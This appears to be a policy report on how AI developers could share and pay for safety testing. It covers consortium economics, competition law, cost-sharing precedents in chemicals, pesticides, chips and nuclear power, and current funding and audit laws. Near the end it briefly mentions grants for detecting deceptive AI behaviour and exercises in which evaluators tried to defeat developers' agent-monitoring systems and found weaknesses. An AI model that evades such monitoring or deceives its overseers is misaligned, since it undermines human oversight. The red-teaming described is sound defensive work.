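In the earlier example, six identical developers each value a published test suite at 8√G. If k of them form a consortium and buy the suite that is best for them, it costs 16k², and each member pays 16k for a net benefit of 16k. A member that leaves pays nothing and can still use the smaller suite that the others buy, which is worth 32(k − 1) to it.

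| Members | Cost of the suite | Net benefit of each member | Net benefit after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 144 | 48 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 | 64 | 96 |
| 6 | 576 | 96 | 160 |

Only a consortium of two is stable. Each of the other four developers would get 64 from the consortium's suite by staying out, compared with 48 by joining as the third member. The six developers' total net benefit would be 320, compared with 576 if all of them joined. The stable size would still be two if the industry had more developers.

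A minimum-membership clause can change this. If the agreement takes effect only when all six developers sign, a developer gets 96 by signing and at most 32 by refusing, which is the value of the small suite that voluntary giving would provide. Like a pledge with a threshold, the clause carries a risk of holdouts. The other members might also not carry out the threat to cancel the agreement. If one developer stayed out, the remaining five would each get 80 by continuing and at most 32 by giving up, so they would want to drop the clause. To make the threat believable, members could deposit their dues with a trustee who must return them if anyone is missing.

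The same threat is more believable for testing capacity. Suppose Developer 3 leaves the scheme in the original example, where tests don't benefit others, but keeps hiring from the same pool of experts at the same average price. If Developers 1 and 2 still choose the bookings that are best for the two of them together, they run 1.5 and 2.5 tests, while Developer 3 runs 3.7. Developer 3's net benefit rises to 20.5, compared with 16.5 inside the scheme with a fixed price of 12. The two remaining members get 19.5 between them, slightly less than the 19.7 they would get under average-cost pricing with no agreement, because their restraint mainly lets Developer 3 run more tests. They would therefore do better to end the agreement, which would reduce Developer 3's net benefit to 16.3. If Developer 3 expects this, it has a small reason to stay, since it gets 16.5 inside the scheme.

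A consortium can also withhold its results from non-members. Without access to the others' suite, a developer that left the group of six would have to buy its own, and its net benefit would be 16 instead of 96, so all six would stay. But exclusion is wasteful, because one more user would add nothing to the cost of the suite. It may also harm the public, because the excluded developer will release models after weaker tests.

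An access fee would be a gentler alternative. The suite that five members would buy is worth 160 to an outsider, so a fee of 64 or more would leave the outsider no better off than a member. The consortium could also reserve its test environments for members and those who pay the fee, but tell every developer about any newly discovered danger in their models. This would protect the public while still giving developers a reason to join.

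### What competition law allows

Rivals who share testing and exclude others have to consider competition law. American courts judge most joint projects among competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably pass this test, but suggests that a law on shared liability explicitly exempt them to remove any doubt.

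The US authorities issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* describes the guidelines as covering joint ventures, research agreements and exchanges of information. They also set out "safety zones" for collaborations that the authorities would normally leave alone. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a public inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026.

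Excluding rivals carries more legal risk than sharing with them. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative does not automatically break antitrust law by expelling a member, though it may if it has market power or controls something that businesses need to compete. A consortium of two small developers with its own test suite would face little risk. One that included every leading developer and had exclusive contracts with most of the qualified virologists could face liability if it turned a rival away. Yet members have the strongest reason to stay in a consortium when outsiders cannot do without what it offers.

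Charges for testing capacity could also hold down the fees of scarce experts, and a competition authority might see a buyers' cartel in an agreement among the main buyers to hire less. Members could also learn about each other's launch plans from booking data. An independent operator that keeps bookings confidential would reduce this risk. The same risk is another reason to avoid payment rules that reveal each rival's bookings.

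Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit and restrict competition no more than necessary, as long as substantial competition remains. A block exemption automatically clears certain research agreements, including joint technical testing. It covers competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and all of them must have access to the results. A consortium of the leading developers could well exceed the 25% limit. Its agreement might still be lawful, but its members would have to show that it meets the conditions in Article 101.

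*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that many safety collaborations would survive legal scrutiny, but uncertainty keeps developers from attempting them. It recommends new legislation and points to the EU's block exemptions as one possible route. An exemption for safety testing would be most useful if it also specified when a consortium may refuse access, because the law and the need for stability conflict most over refusals.

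### A fee on cooperation between rivals

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a way to fund safety work without government money or compulsion. A matchmaker would arrange deals in which rival developers share computing power, data or discoveries. It would charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers value these deals for commercial reasons, so the fee could pay for work that benefits the public.

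The fee has to meet several conditions:

- It must be lower than the gain from the deal, or developers will not cooperate.
- It must be lower than the cost of arranging the deal without the matchmaker, or developers will deal directly.
- It must equal the expected harm from the deal, because cooperation speeds up AI development and leaves less time for safety research.

In an invented example, two developers are worth 100 each, and a deal would raise their combined value by 5%, or 10. Finding a suitable exchange, agreeing on terms and checking compliance themselves would cost them 6 together. If a matchmaker charges 4 in total, each developer gains 3 by using it and 2 by dealing directly, so both would choose the matchmaker.

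Once the two know each other, they could make the next deal privately and save 2 each. Kapelko proposes excluding anyone caught doing this from future deals. If each developer can expect one deal a year worth 3 to it and values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, an excluded developer loses 27, far more than the 2 it saves. Kapelko adds that there are only a few leading developers, so they can expect to deal with each other again.

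This argument is weakest late in a race, when it matters most. In the example, a developer is better off bypassing the matchmaker if it values next year's gains at less than 40% of this year's. A developer that expects to win the race within months might well value them that little. The calculation also assumes that the matchmaker always detects private deals. And if the other developers coordinate to shut out a rival, they may face competition-law limits on exclusion, even if the matchmaker is efficient.

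### How to measure the fee

Kapelko's formula for the right fee is

r = λe^(−λT) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ

Here λ is the rate at which safety research makes progress, T is the time until release, D is the damage from a disaster, k − 1 is the proportional gain from a deal and μ is the growth rate of a developer's value. The first factor, λe^(−λT), is the safety lost for each year of lost time. The last factor is the time by which a deal brings release forward.

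With λ = 0.1, T = 5, k = 1.05 and μ = 0.2, the fee is about 3% of D. If a disaster would cost 100, the fee is 3 and developers use the matchmaker. If it would cost more than about 200, which is only as much as the two developers are worth, the correct fee is above 6, so they would deal directly and pay nothing. If direct deals were also too expensive, a fee above 10 would stop cooperation. This might be the right outcome, but it would leave the research fund empty. The mechanism therefore raises money only when the expected harm from a deal is fairly small, which is hard to reconcile with its purpose of preventing catastrophe.

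The formula may also count the harm twice. In the example, the deal brings each developer's release forward by a quarter of a year, and Kapelko's formula adds the two to get half a year. Adding them is correct if each developer could cause a separate disaster, but if only the first release matters, the fee should be half as large. Kapelko acknowledges that nobody has an accepted way to measure D or the safety lost per year, and compares the problem to estimating the social cost of carbon, though economists have long temperature records to use for that estimate.

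Even a correct fee would not guarantee that the research it funds undid the harm. The fee equals the expected damage from a deal, but how much safety the money buys depends on how productive alignment research is.

### Whether the funded research speeds up AI

Some alignment research also makes AI systems more capable. Kapelko uses ρ for the share of the money that has this effect, and compares how fast safety improves with how fast developers approach the point at which they would race to release. Above a critical value of ρ, safety can never improve fast enough, however many deals the matchmaker arranges, because the extra money from more deals speeds up the race more than it improves safety. Under a more exact version of the safety calculation, very large numbers of deals are harmful even if ρ is only slightly above zero.

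Kapelko would therefore fund only projects with a low ρ, and proposes to estimate it from the correlation between a safety benchmark and AI models' general capabilities, a measure Ren and colleagues used in their work on "safetywashing". But ρ is a share of spending, which the correlation doesn't measure. A benchmark can correlate closely with general capabilities because better models do well on it, even if the research behind it did nothing to improve them. Work that no benchmark measures would have no score. Kapelko concedes that ρ may never reach zero for research into how AI systems work internally.

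The comparison also leaves out the speed-up from the deals themselves, which is 5% per deal in the example, though it counts the capability gains that leak from funded research. One deal a year would raise the growth rate of a developer's value from 20% to about 25% and cut the time available to the fund by a fifth, even if none of the research leaked. Kapelko argues that the matchmaker would not make things worse because existing alignment funding leaks as well. But philanthropists who fund alignment research do not have to help rivals build AI faster to raise the money.

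A testing consortium could borrow the idea with less risk by charging for cooperation that does not speed up development. For example, it could add a small fee to each use of a shared secure facility and spend the proceeds on tests that mainly benefit the public. Members would pay as long as the facility was worth more to them than the alternatives, and the consortium could raise at most what they saved by sharing it.

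## How competitors in other industries have split the cost of shared testing and research

Competitors in four other industries have shared the cost of safety data, research or inspections, in some cases for decades. Chemical and pesticide makers do it because the law requires it, and chipmakers did it to save money. Nuclear operators do it partly because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. All four schemes use simple rules, such as equal shares or a percentage of sales, rather than Groves-type payments.

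### Equal shares with refunds: EU chemicals law

Companies that make or import chemicals in the European Union must register them under a law called REACH and supply data on their hazards. Companies registering the same chemical must share data and submit it jointly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* governs how they divide the cost. They can negotiate their own formula, but if they fail to agree, each pays an equal share. In either case, a company pays only for the data its own registration requires.

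Suppose three companies all need basic tests costing 30. The second and third also need tests costing 24, and the third alone needs a final set costing 20. If the companies that need each set split its cost equally, the three pay 10, 22 and 42 in total. This works like serial cost sharing, because no company pays towards tests that only others need.

The agreement must also provide refunds when another company joins later. If two companies have paid 30 each for data costing 60, a third pays 20 and the first two get 10 back each. A fourth then pays 15, and the other three get 5 back each. In general, when a company joins as member number k and the data cost C, it pays C/k and each earlier member receives

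C/(k − 1) − C/k = C/(k(k − 1))

Every company ends up paying the same amount, and the budget balances at every stage. A company therefore cannot reduce its share by waiting, but it keeps its money for longer and avoids the risk that nobody else will join. The first companies bear that risk. If they expect four members and only two register, each pays 30 instead of 15.

The Commission adopted these rules because it concluded, after the registration deadlines of 2010 and 2013, that data sharing had fallen short of expectations and that small and medium-sized companies had suffered most. It gives no figures. Companies must now itemise the cost of each piece of data, justify their administrative costs, and keep yearly records of costs and of payments from newcomers for at least 12 years. Members of an older agreement may unanimously waive itemised costs and refunds, but a newcomer can still insist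 on both.

Equal shares may work against small companies. A large company can refuse to agree to a formula based on sales, and the equal split then applies. A small rival that needs the same data would pay as much as the large one.

The European Chemicals Agency settles disputes, considering whether each side has met its duties on openness and fairness. It can also let a newcomer rely on data that earlier registrants submitted. A newcomer that does not need to share tests on vertebrate animals can instead submit its own data separately, which limits how much the other registrants can charge it.

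### Compensation by later entrants: US pesticide law

The US pesticide law, FIFRA, lets one company pay for all the tests and makes later companies that use them compensate it. For pesticides with active ingredients first registered after September 1978, the company that submitted the data has exclusive use of it for 10 years (federal court ruling in *Union Carbide v. Ruckelshaus*, 1983). Under the United States Code, other companies can rely on data that is no longer exclusive, but they have to offer compensation for 15 years after its submission. If the two sides have not agreed after 90 days, either can start binding arbitration.

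The 15 years include the exclusive period, so a company that waits for exclusivity to end must pay only if it enters within about the next five years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can extend exclusive use in some cases, such as when growers have too few effective alternatives. It can also grant exclusive use of new data that supports adding a minor use to an existing product, according to its *Pesticide Registration Manual Chapter 10* (2021). Exclusivity then rewards companies for tests that a small market might not otherwise support.

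The law gives no formula for the compensation. Congress left the companies and the arbitrators to divide the testing costs, according to *Determining Compensation*, an article in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*. This led to a lawsuit between PPG and Stauffer. Arbitrators had awarded Stauffer half of its direct testing cost ($1,465,000) plus a continuing royalty, and PPG argued that the arbitrators could make it share only the actual cost of producing the data (*PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co.*, 1986).

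One economic argument for paying the first company more than half is that it risked paying for tests of a product that failed. Suppose a set of tests costs 10, and half of all sets end with a product that nobody can sell. A company then spends 20 on average for each successful product. A newcomer that waits for a success and pays 5, half the cost of the successful tests, bears only a quarter of that average. On the other hand, the first company has already had years of sales without competition. Unlike a single payment, a royalty also raises the newcomer's cost for every unit it sells.

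Both sides have reason to cooperate with the arbitrators. According to the Supreme Court case *Thomas v. Union Carbide*, the EPA must cancel a newcomer's registration if the newcomer breaks the rules, and it can use the data owner's data without compensation if the owner breaks them. Arbitration was a compromise within the industry. The large manufacturers wanted to keep compensation, while litigation had been blocking later entrants since 1972.

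Arbitration did not end the litigation, but newcomers no longer have to wait for it to finish before they start selling. Griffin relied on 118 studies by a rival, Cheminova, to register the insecticide malathion. It received its registrations in 1998 and began selling while the two companies still disagreed about how much it should pay for the studies. About four years later, a court ruled in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002) that the arbitrators' award was enforceable.

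This arrangement resembles the access fee that a testing consortium could charge outsiders, with an arbitrator setting the fee if the two sides disagree. It also uses exclusion, but only for a limited time.

### Dues and a federal match: SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers voluntarily founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve manufacturing methods through joint research, after Japanese producers had greatly increased their share of the world market. A 1984 law had already given registered research consortia a partial exemption from antitrust rules.

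SEMATECH's members paid 1% of their semiconductor sales each year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). The US Department of Defense contributed just under half of the annual budget of about $200 million. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each.

The minimum stopped companies from joining for a token sum, but it made membership expensive for small ones. A company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5% of that, while one with $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. Executives at smaller companies, including Cypress Semiconductor, said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

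At first, equipment makers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's knowledge for two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly to the sales ban, and SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991. It also ended members' exclusive use of its knowledge. Members kept the right to buy new equipment first, which could still put them six to nine months ahead of non-members.

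Three SEMATECH members announced in 1992 and 1993 that they were leaving, complaining that it was giving money to equipment companies instead of developing manufacturing processes. Spending on projects with equipment makers had risen from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years, out of a 1991 budget of $233 million. Non-members could eventually buy the improved machines too, so the shift to equipment projects also gave members less reason to stay.

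Irwin and Klenow tested whether SEMATECH committed its members to research they would otherwise have left to others, or saved them from duplicating each other's work. In the first case, members' total research spending should have risen, by at most the $100 million a year they contributed. In the second, it should have fallen. Irwin and Klenow compared 71 US companies, six of them members, between 1970 and 1993, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for industry-wide changes. They estimated that membership lowered research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or roughly $300 million a year in total.

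Their model suggests that joint research can pay even if each member uses little of it. Suppose 14 equal members each contribute 1% of their sales and the government doubles the total. SEMATECH then spends an amount equal to 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar of this replaces θ dollars of research at each member, a member's total research spending, including dues, falls by

28θ − 1

per cent of its sales. A fall of 1.4% implies that θ is about 0.09, so a dollar of joint research replaced only about 9 cents of each member's own. Without the government's money, the formula becomes 14θ − 1, and each member would still save about 0.2% of its sales.

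These figures are only a rough guide because the estimate behind them is weak. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, report that Irwin and Klenow switched two sets of results and that one estimate, printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been about 0.01. They also found that 12 of the 71 companies did not produce semiconductors directly. They concluded from better data, which ran to 1998, that SEMATECH probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, but their own estimates had wide margins of error.

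Flamm and Wang also dispute Irwin and Klenow's claim that there is no case for a subsidy if members are only avoiding duplicate work. Sharing early research can make a company's own later projects profitable, so members may do more research in total even if none of it benefits outsiders. A company may also invest too little in research if it cannot charge every user what that research is worth to them.

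Members' behaviour after federal funding ended is better evidence that SEMATECH was useful to them. The funding stopped in fiscal 1996 by mutual agreement, and members increased their contributions afterwards. SEMATECH then reorganised to admit foreign companies, although it had turned away a Japanese-owned producer in 1988. When Flamm and Wang wrote, it had eight American and five foreign members. Members clearly considered the established programme worth paying for, but we can't tell from this whether they would have started it without government money.

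### Dues backed by insurance: nuclear power

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It evaluates plants, accredits their training programmes and circulates lessons from equipment failures and mistakes. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), operators realised that one company's actions could affect all of them.

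Members pay dues based on how many plant sites and reactors they have. In 2007, INPO had 27 members and a budget of $81.6 million, or about $3 million per member. The budget is now about $110 million, according to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). Members also lend employees, who make up about a third of INPO's technical staff, and the industry expected to lend another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

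A member's dues do not depend on how much of INPO's time it uses. Members could overuse INPO's experts if they booked evaluations themselves, but INPO decides when to visit. It evaluates each plant about every two years and gives weaker plants extra attention.

INPO rates a plant's overall performance from 1 to 5 and reports the result to the operator's chief executive. Members must keep the reports confidential and may not use them for commercial advantage. But members that belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, have instructed INPO to share their reports with the insurer, which checks them for problems that could affect a plant's insurability.

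If a member refuses to fix a serious problem, INPO can take the matter to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO said in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would make insurance harder to get. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that insurers also consult INPO's best practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what premium to charge. It is less clear how much a better rating lowers the premium, so the threat of losing cover may matter more than any discount.

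The industry's safety record improved after INPO began. In the early 1980s, a typical plant ran at 63% of its capacity and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median plant ran at more than 91% of capacity, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Not all of this can be credited to INPO, because the NRC was regulating the same plants. Every operator was also a member, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Camacho cites research from 1998 that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

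An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. At that cost, preventing 11 such shutdowns a year across the industry would save INPO's members as much as they contribute in total.

INPO has had more trouble attracting new companies. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit, partly because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). Many start-ups have only designs so far, and no operating plant that could lose its insurance.

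One critic, Jack Devanney, argues that INPO is a monopoly controlled by large operators, which have little reason to welcome new competitors. He also claims that a plant's dues are about as high as its liability premium. INPO's own account supports his point about control, since it shows that all 14 members of its board in 2007 were chief executives or presidents of member companies. A testing consortium that wants small developers to join may need to reserve some board seats for them.

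### How AI testing differs

| Scheme | What companies pay | Closest mechanism | Why they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | A negotiated or equal share, with refunds when others join | Serial cost sharing | They need the data to register a chemical |
| FIFRA | A negotiated or arbitrated sum | Access fee after a period of exclusion | They need the data to register a pesticide |
| SEMATECH | 1% of chip sales, within limits | Dues based on size, with an outside match until 1996 | They save on research and get equipment early |
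| INPO | An amount based on sites and reactors | Dues, with the operator limiting use | They need insurance and fear an accident at another plant |

The two voluntary schemes began in unusual circumstances, SEMATECH with the federal match and INPO in the same year as a major accident. INPO is the better precedent for a consortium without an outside subsidy, although it has the tax status of a charity.

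None of these schemes charges for scarce capacity, as Sweden does for nitrogen oxide emissions. A chemical study does not become less accurate when another company uses it. The four cases are therefore more useful as models for funding common test suites than for preventing overuse of experts or unseen test items. Even for test suites, the comparison with chemicals is limited, because two companies that register the same chemical can use the same result, while AI developers have different models and must test each one.

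AI developers also work much faster. Chemical companies can use a study for many years, so a two-year dispute does little harm. An AI test may stay useful for only months, and FIFRA's 90-day negotiation period could take up much of that time. A consortium could give newcomers immediate access, as FIFRA does, but set the price in advance with a formula that accounts for the test's age.

Suppose three developers each pay 20 for a suite that costs 60 and should remain useful for a year. If a fourth joins after six months, half of the suite's useful life remains, which is worth 30 at cost. The newcomer pays a quarter of that, or 7.5, and the first three get 2.5 back each. The newcomer therefore pays the same as the others for the last six months and nothing for the months it missed.

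There are few leading AI developers, so a consortium of them is more vulnerable when a member leaves. If members share costs equally, one departure raises the others' dues by 4% in a group of 27, the size of INPO in 2007, by 8% in a group of 14, like the early SEMATECH, and by 20% in a group of six. Refunds from later entrants are also less certain, because few other developers might join.

SEMATECH protected its budget by requiring members to give two years' notice before leaving, but this may be too long for AI companies whose plans change quickly. Under REACH, a company that has stopped making or importing a chemical may still owe its share of the cost if the authorities later order a further evaluation. An AI testing consortium could similarly let members leave at short notice but require them to pay their share of any test suite it had already commissioned.

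If dues depend on revenue, members have to agree which revenue counts. SEMATECH counted only semiconductor sales, because members such as IBM and AT&T also had large businesses in other fields. An AI consortium would face the same issue with Google and Microsoft, which would pay for nearly everything if dues were based on total revenue. AI revenue would be a fairer basis, but it is harder to measure when a company sells AI as part of a larger product. A consortium with only a few members could instead negotiate fixed shares each year, as long as the members agreed in advance what would happen if negotiations failed.

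## How joint AI safety testing is paid for

As of late 2026, the leading AI developers pay dues to industry bodies that write guidance and build benchmarks. Some outside evaluators charge for their tests, and others rely on donations. The developers do not yet have a joint body like INPO, which inspects all its members and bills them for the work. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to buy an independent audit every year.

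### Dues at two industry bodies

The closest thing to a consortium is the Frontier Model Forum, which had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The money comes from member companies' fees, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum does not appear to have published how much each member pays or how it sets the fees. A 2024 version of its *Membership* page required only that members support its safety work financially for at least three years.

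If the six companies on the Forum's board had contributed equal shares of its $3 million revenue in 2025, each would have paid $500,000, about what *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates one audit of the lightest kind would cost. The full $3 million would have bought five to ten such audits.

The Forum does not spend its money that way. Its programmes, which took between 55% and 61% of its spending in the two years, produce guidance on testing, bring experts together and support research. In March 2025, its members also agreed to tell each other about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in AI models. An agreement like this would give rivals the benefit of a developer's test, which was worth 3.5 to each of them in the earlier example. But the Forum describes no reward for a member that reports a finding, and each member receives the others' reports no matter how little it tests.

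MLCommons, a consortium with more than 125 members, builds benchmarks for the AI industry, including the safety benchmark AILuminate. Its *Get Involved* lists an annual membership fee of $90,000 for companies with at least 500 full-time employees and $18,000 for those with 10 to 499. New members also pay a one-time initiation fee equal to their annual fee. Academics, individuals and organisations with fewer than ten employees pay nothing. Both annual fees are 20% higher than in *Join Our Community*, a 2024 version of the price list.

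MLCommons bases its dues on company size, but the steps are large. A company's dues rise by $72,000 a year when it hires its 500th employee, then stay the same even if it grows to 50,000. The fee is tiny for the largest developers. Six of them would together contribute $540,000 a year, so MLCommons depends on having many other members.

The fee is the same however often a member runs a benchmark. This suits a common test suite, but it would suit unseen test items less well, since members would have no reason to use them sparingly. MLCommons also lets non-members join the group that works on AILuminate, so it relies on other benefits to keep its paying members, who get a vote, a say in future plans and the right to submit results for publication. It reports changes in its membership to the US competition authorities, and doing so can limit antitrust claims against it to actual damages (Department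 of Justice, *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, 2025).

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund pays for work that the Forum's dues do not cover. The $12 million fund was set up in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. In its first round, it gave $4 million to 12 recipients for tests of biological risk, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deceptive behaviour in AI systems. In November 2025, it gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in a second round, for work that included cybersecurity and tests of AI agents. The average grant was therefore about $330,000 in the first round and $475,000 in the second.

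The two rounds total about $9.2 million, although the Forum's executive director puts the total allocated at more than $10 million. At most $2.8 million is left, before running costs. Neither the annual report nor the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the split between companies and philanthropists, so readers cannot tell how large a fund the four companies would have created by themselves.

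Judging by the fund's awards, the Forum's dues are far too low to support a steady supply of new tests. The fund awarded roughly $4.6 million a year over its first two years or so. To continue at that rate without outside money, the Forum's members would have to pay $7.6 million a year instead of $3 million, which is a small sum for companies of their size.

### Payment in kind

Developers can also exchange testing work instead of money. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each using its own safety tests. An exchange like this needs no operator and no fee, as long as both sides get about as much as they give.

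Suppose, with invented figures, that testing a rival's model costs 4 and the results are worth 6 to the rival. If each developer tests one model, each gains 2. But if Developer 1 releases two models a year and Developer 2 releases one, Developer 2 spends 8 on testing two models and receives results worth 6, so it loses 2, while Developer 1 gains 8. A payment of 5 from Developer 1 to Developer 2 would leave each with a gain of 3, but they would then have to agree on a price, which they had avoided by exchanging tests.

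A developer may also test its rival's model carelessly. If it spends 1 on a careless test instead of 4 on a careful one, it saves 3 and the rival bears the loss. The developer may still take care if it expects another exchange next year and wants a careful test in return. Larger groups would find it harder to keep such favours even. An operator could help by keeping accounts in expert hours, so that a member earns an hour of testing for each hour its staff spend on another member's model. These accounts would always balance, but they would not spread out demand when several members wanted tests in the same month.

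### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their most advanced systems, relies on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. *Featured Research* says METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, which include tests of new models and reviews of developers' own risk reports.

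METR has become stricter about gifts from individuals. According to *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, it was once open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction.

Developers still contribute in kind. They give METR access to their models and large amounts of free use, which would otherwise be a major cost, and their staff spend time on the work. METR's donors pay for its researchers and have become much more generous. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. This is almost 24 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue for 2025, although METR may spend it over several years.

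Some of this money pays for evaluators who work inside the companies. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

Donors can easily support visits of this length, but permanent evaluators would cost far more. If six developers each hosted two evaluators all year, at $400,000 per evaluator in pay and support, the total would be $4.8 million, more than the Forum's revenue. METR could not take part under its present rules if developers paid this bill.

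Other independent AI research also depends on donors. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, received $22.7 million in October 2026 from a single funder, Coefficient Giving, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Large donations like this can stop abruptly if the funder changes its priorities.

### Evaluators that charge for their work

Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, takes the opposite approach. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says evaluators should receive fair pay and that it generally asks clients for the market value of its work. It will not accept a fee that depends on the outcome. It also refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

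Charging clients makes an evaluator less dependent on donors and gives developers a reason to limit their requests. At the fixed price of 12 in the running example, a consortium could return its surplus of 36 to its members, while independent evaluators would keep it. Developers would have to weigh the convenience of buying tests separately against the money a consortium could save them.

A market rate will not always be this high. An evaluator may charge every client the same rate all year and make them wait when it is busy. Demand would then be limited by the queue rather than the price, and a delayed launch might cost developers more than a higher fee.

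### Who pays under the laws of 2026

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its audit requirement covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, each covered developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. A developer that crosses the threshold later has 90 days to meet this requirement.

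Each developer pays for its own audit. At the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the lightest kind of audit would cost six developers a total of $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year, about as much as the Frontier Model Forum's revenue. Nobody has yet carried out an Illinois audit, so those may cost more or less. The Illinois law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is more than the price of a light audit but might be less than the price of a thorough one, so a developer that considered only money could prefer to pay the first fine, though not the second.

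Under the Illinois law, an auditor must assess whether a developer has complied with the law and with its own published safety framework. The auditor could do this largely by examining tests that others had run, so the audits do not replace dangerous-capability tests. When developers release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played. This may increase demand for outside tests, but the law doesn't set up a fund to pay for them.

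Illinois has one shared charge, which lets the state's emergency management agency recover the cost of running the law from large developers pro rata. If the agency split costs of $1.2 million equally, six developers would each pay $200,000, and seven would each pay about $171,000. The budget would always balance because the law lets the agency collect its actual costs. The agency could also base the shares on revenue, which would shift most of the bill to the largest companies.

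California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, lets developers decide whether to buy an assessment. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for recognising qualified AI auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations. These auditors may charge the company they assess a reasonable market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

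Two features of the Californian law could still encourage developers to pay. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit that met the recognised standards, although the audit does not settle the case. This benefit goes mainly to the developer that paid for the audit, so rivals cannot get it for free. The agency will also bring together safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Good standards would work like part of a common test suite. The enacted text includes no fee to recover the agency's costs, so taxpayers will presumably pay them.

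New York's RAISE Act imposes safety and reporting duties similar to those in California's earlier law on advanced AI models, but neither law requires an audit like the one in Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Developers in New York and California pay their own compliance costs and decide whether to buy an outside test.

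### When the tested company pays the tester

Illinois, California and Apollo Research all forbid fees that depend on the result. Illinois also bars any other financial interest between auditor and developer, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. These rules prevent the most obvious conflict of interest, in which a company pays more for a good report, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year.

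In a hypothetical example, an evaluator makes a profit of 2 a year from each client and values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's. Keeping a client is worth 18 in future profit. If reporting a serious fault makes the client 30 percentage points more likely to leave, reporting it costs the evaluator 5.4 on average, even though its fee for this year's test is fixed.

A consortium could weaken this pressure by paying evaluators from a common pool and letting the operator decide who tests whom. A developer that disliked a report could no longer choose a more lenient evaluator. But the evaluator would depend on one large buyer, the operator. If it usually tests two members, its place with the operator is worth 36, and a 15% chance of losing it after a harsh report would again cost the evaluator 5.4 on average. Pooled payment therefore helps only if the operator is less than half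 as likely to drop an honest evaluator as a single client would be.

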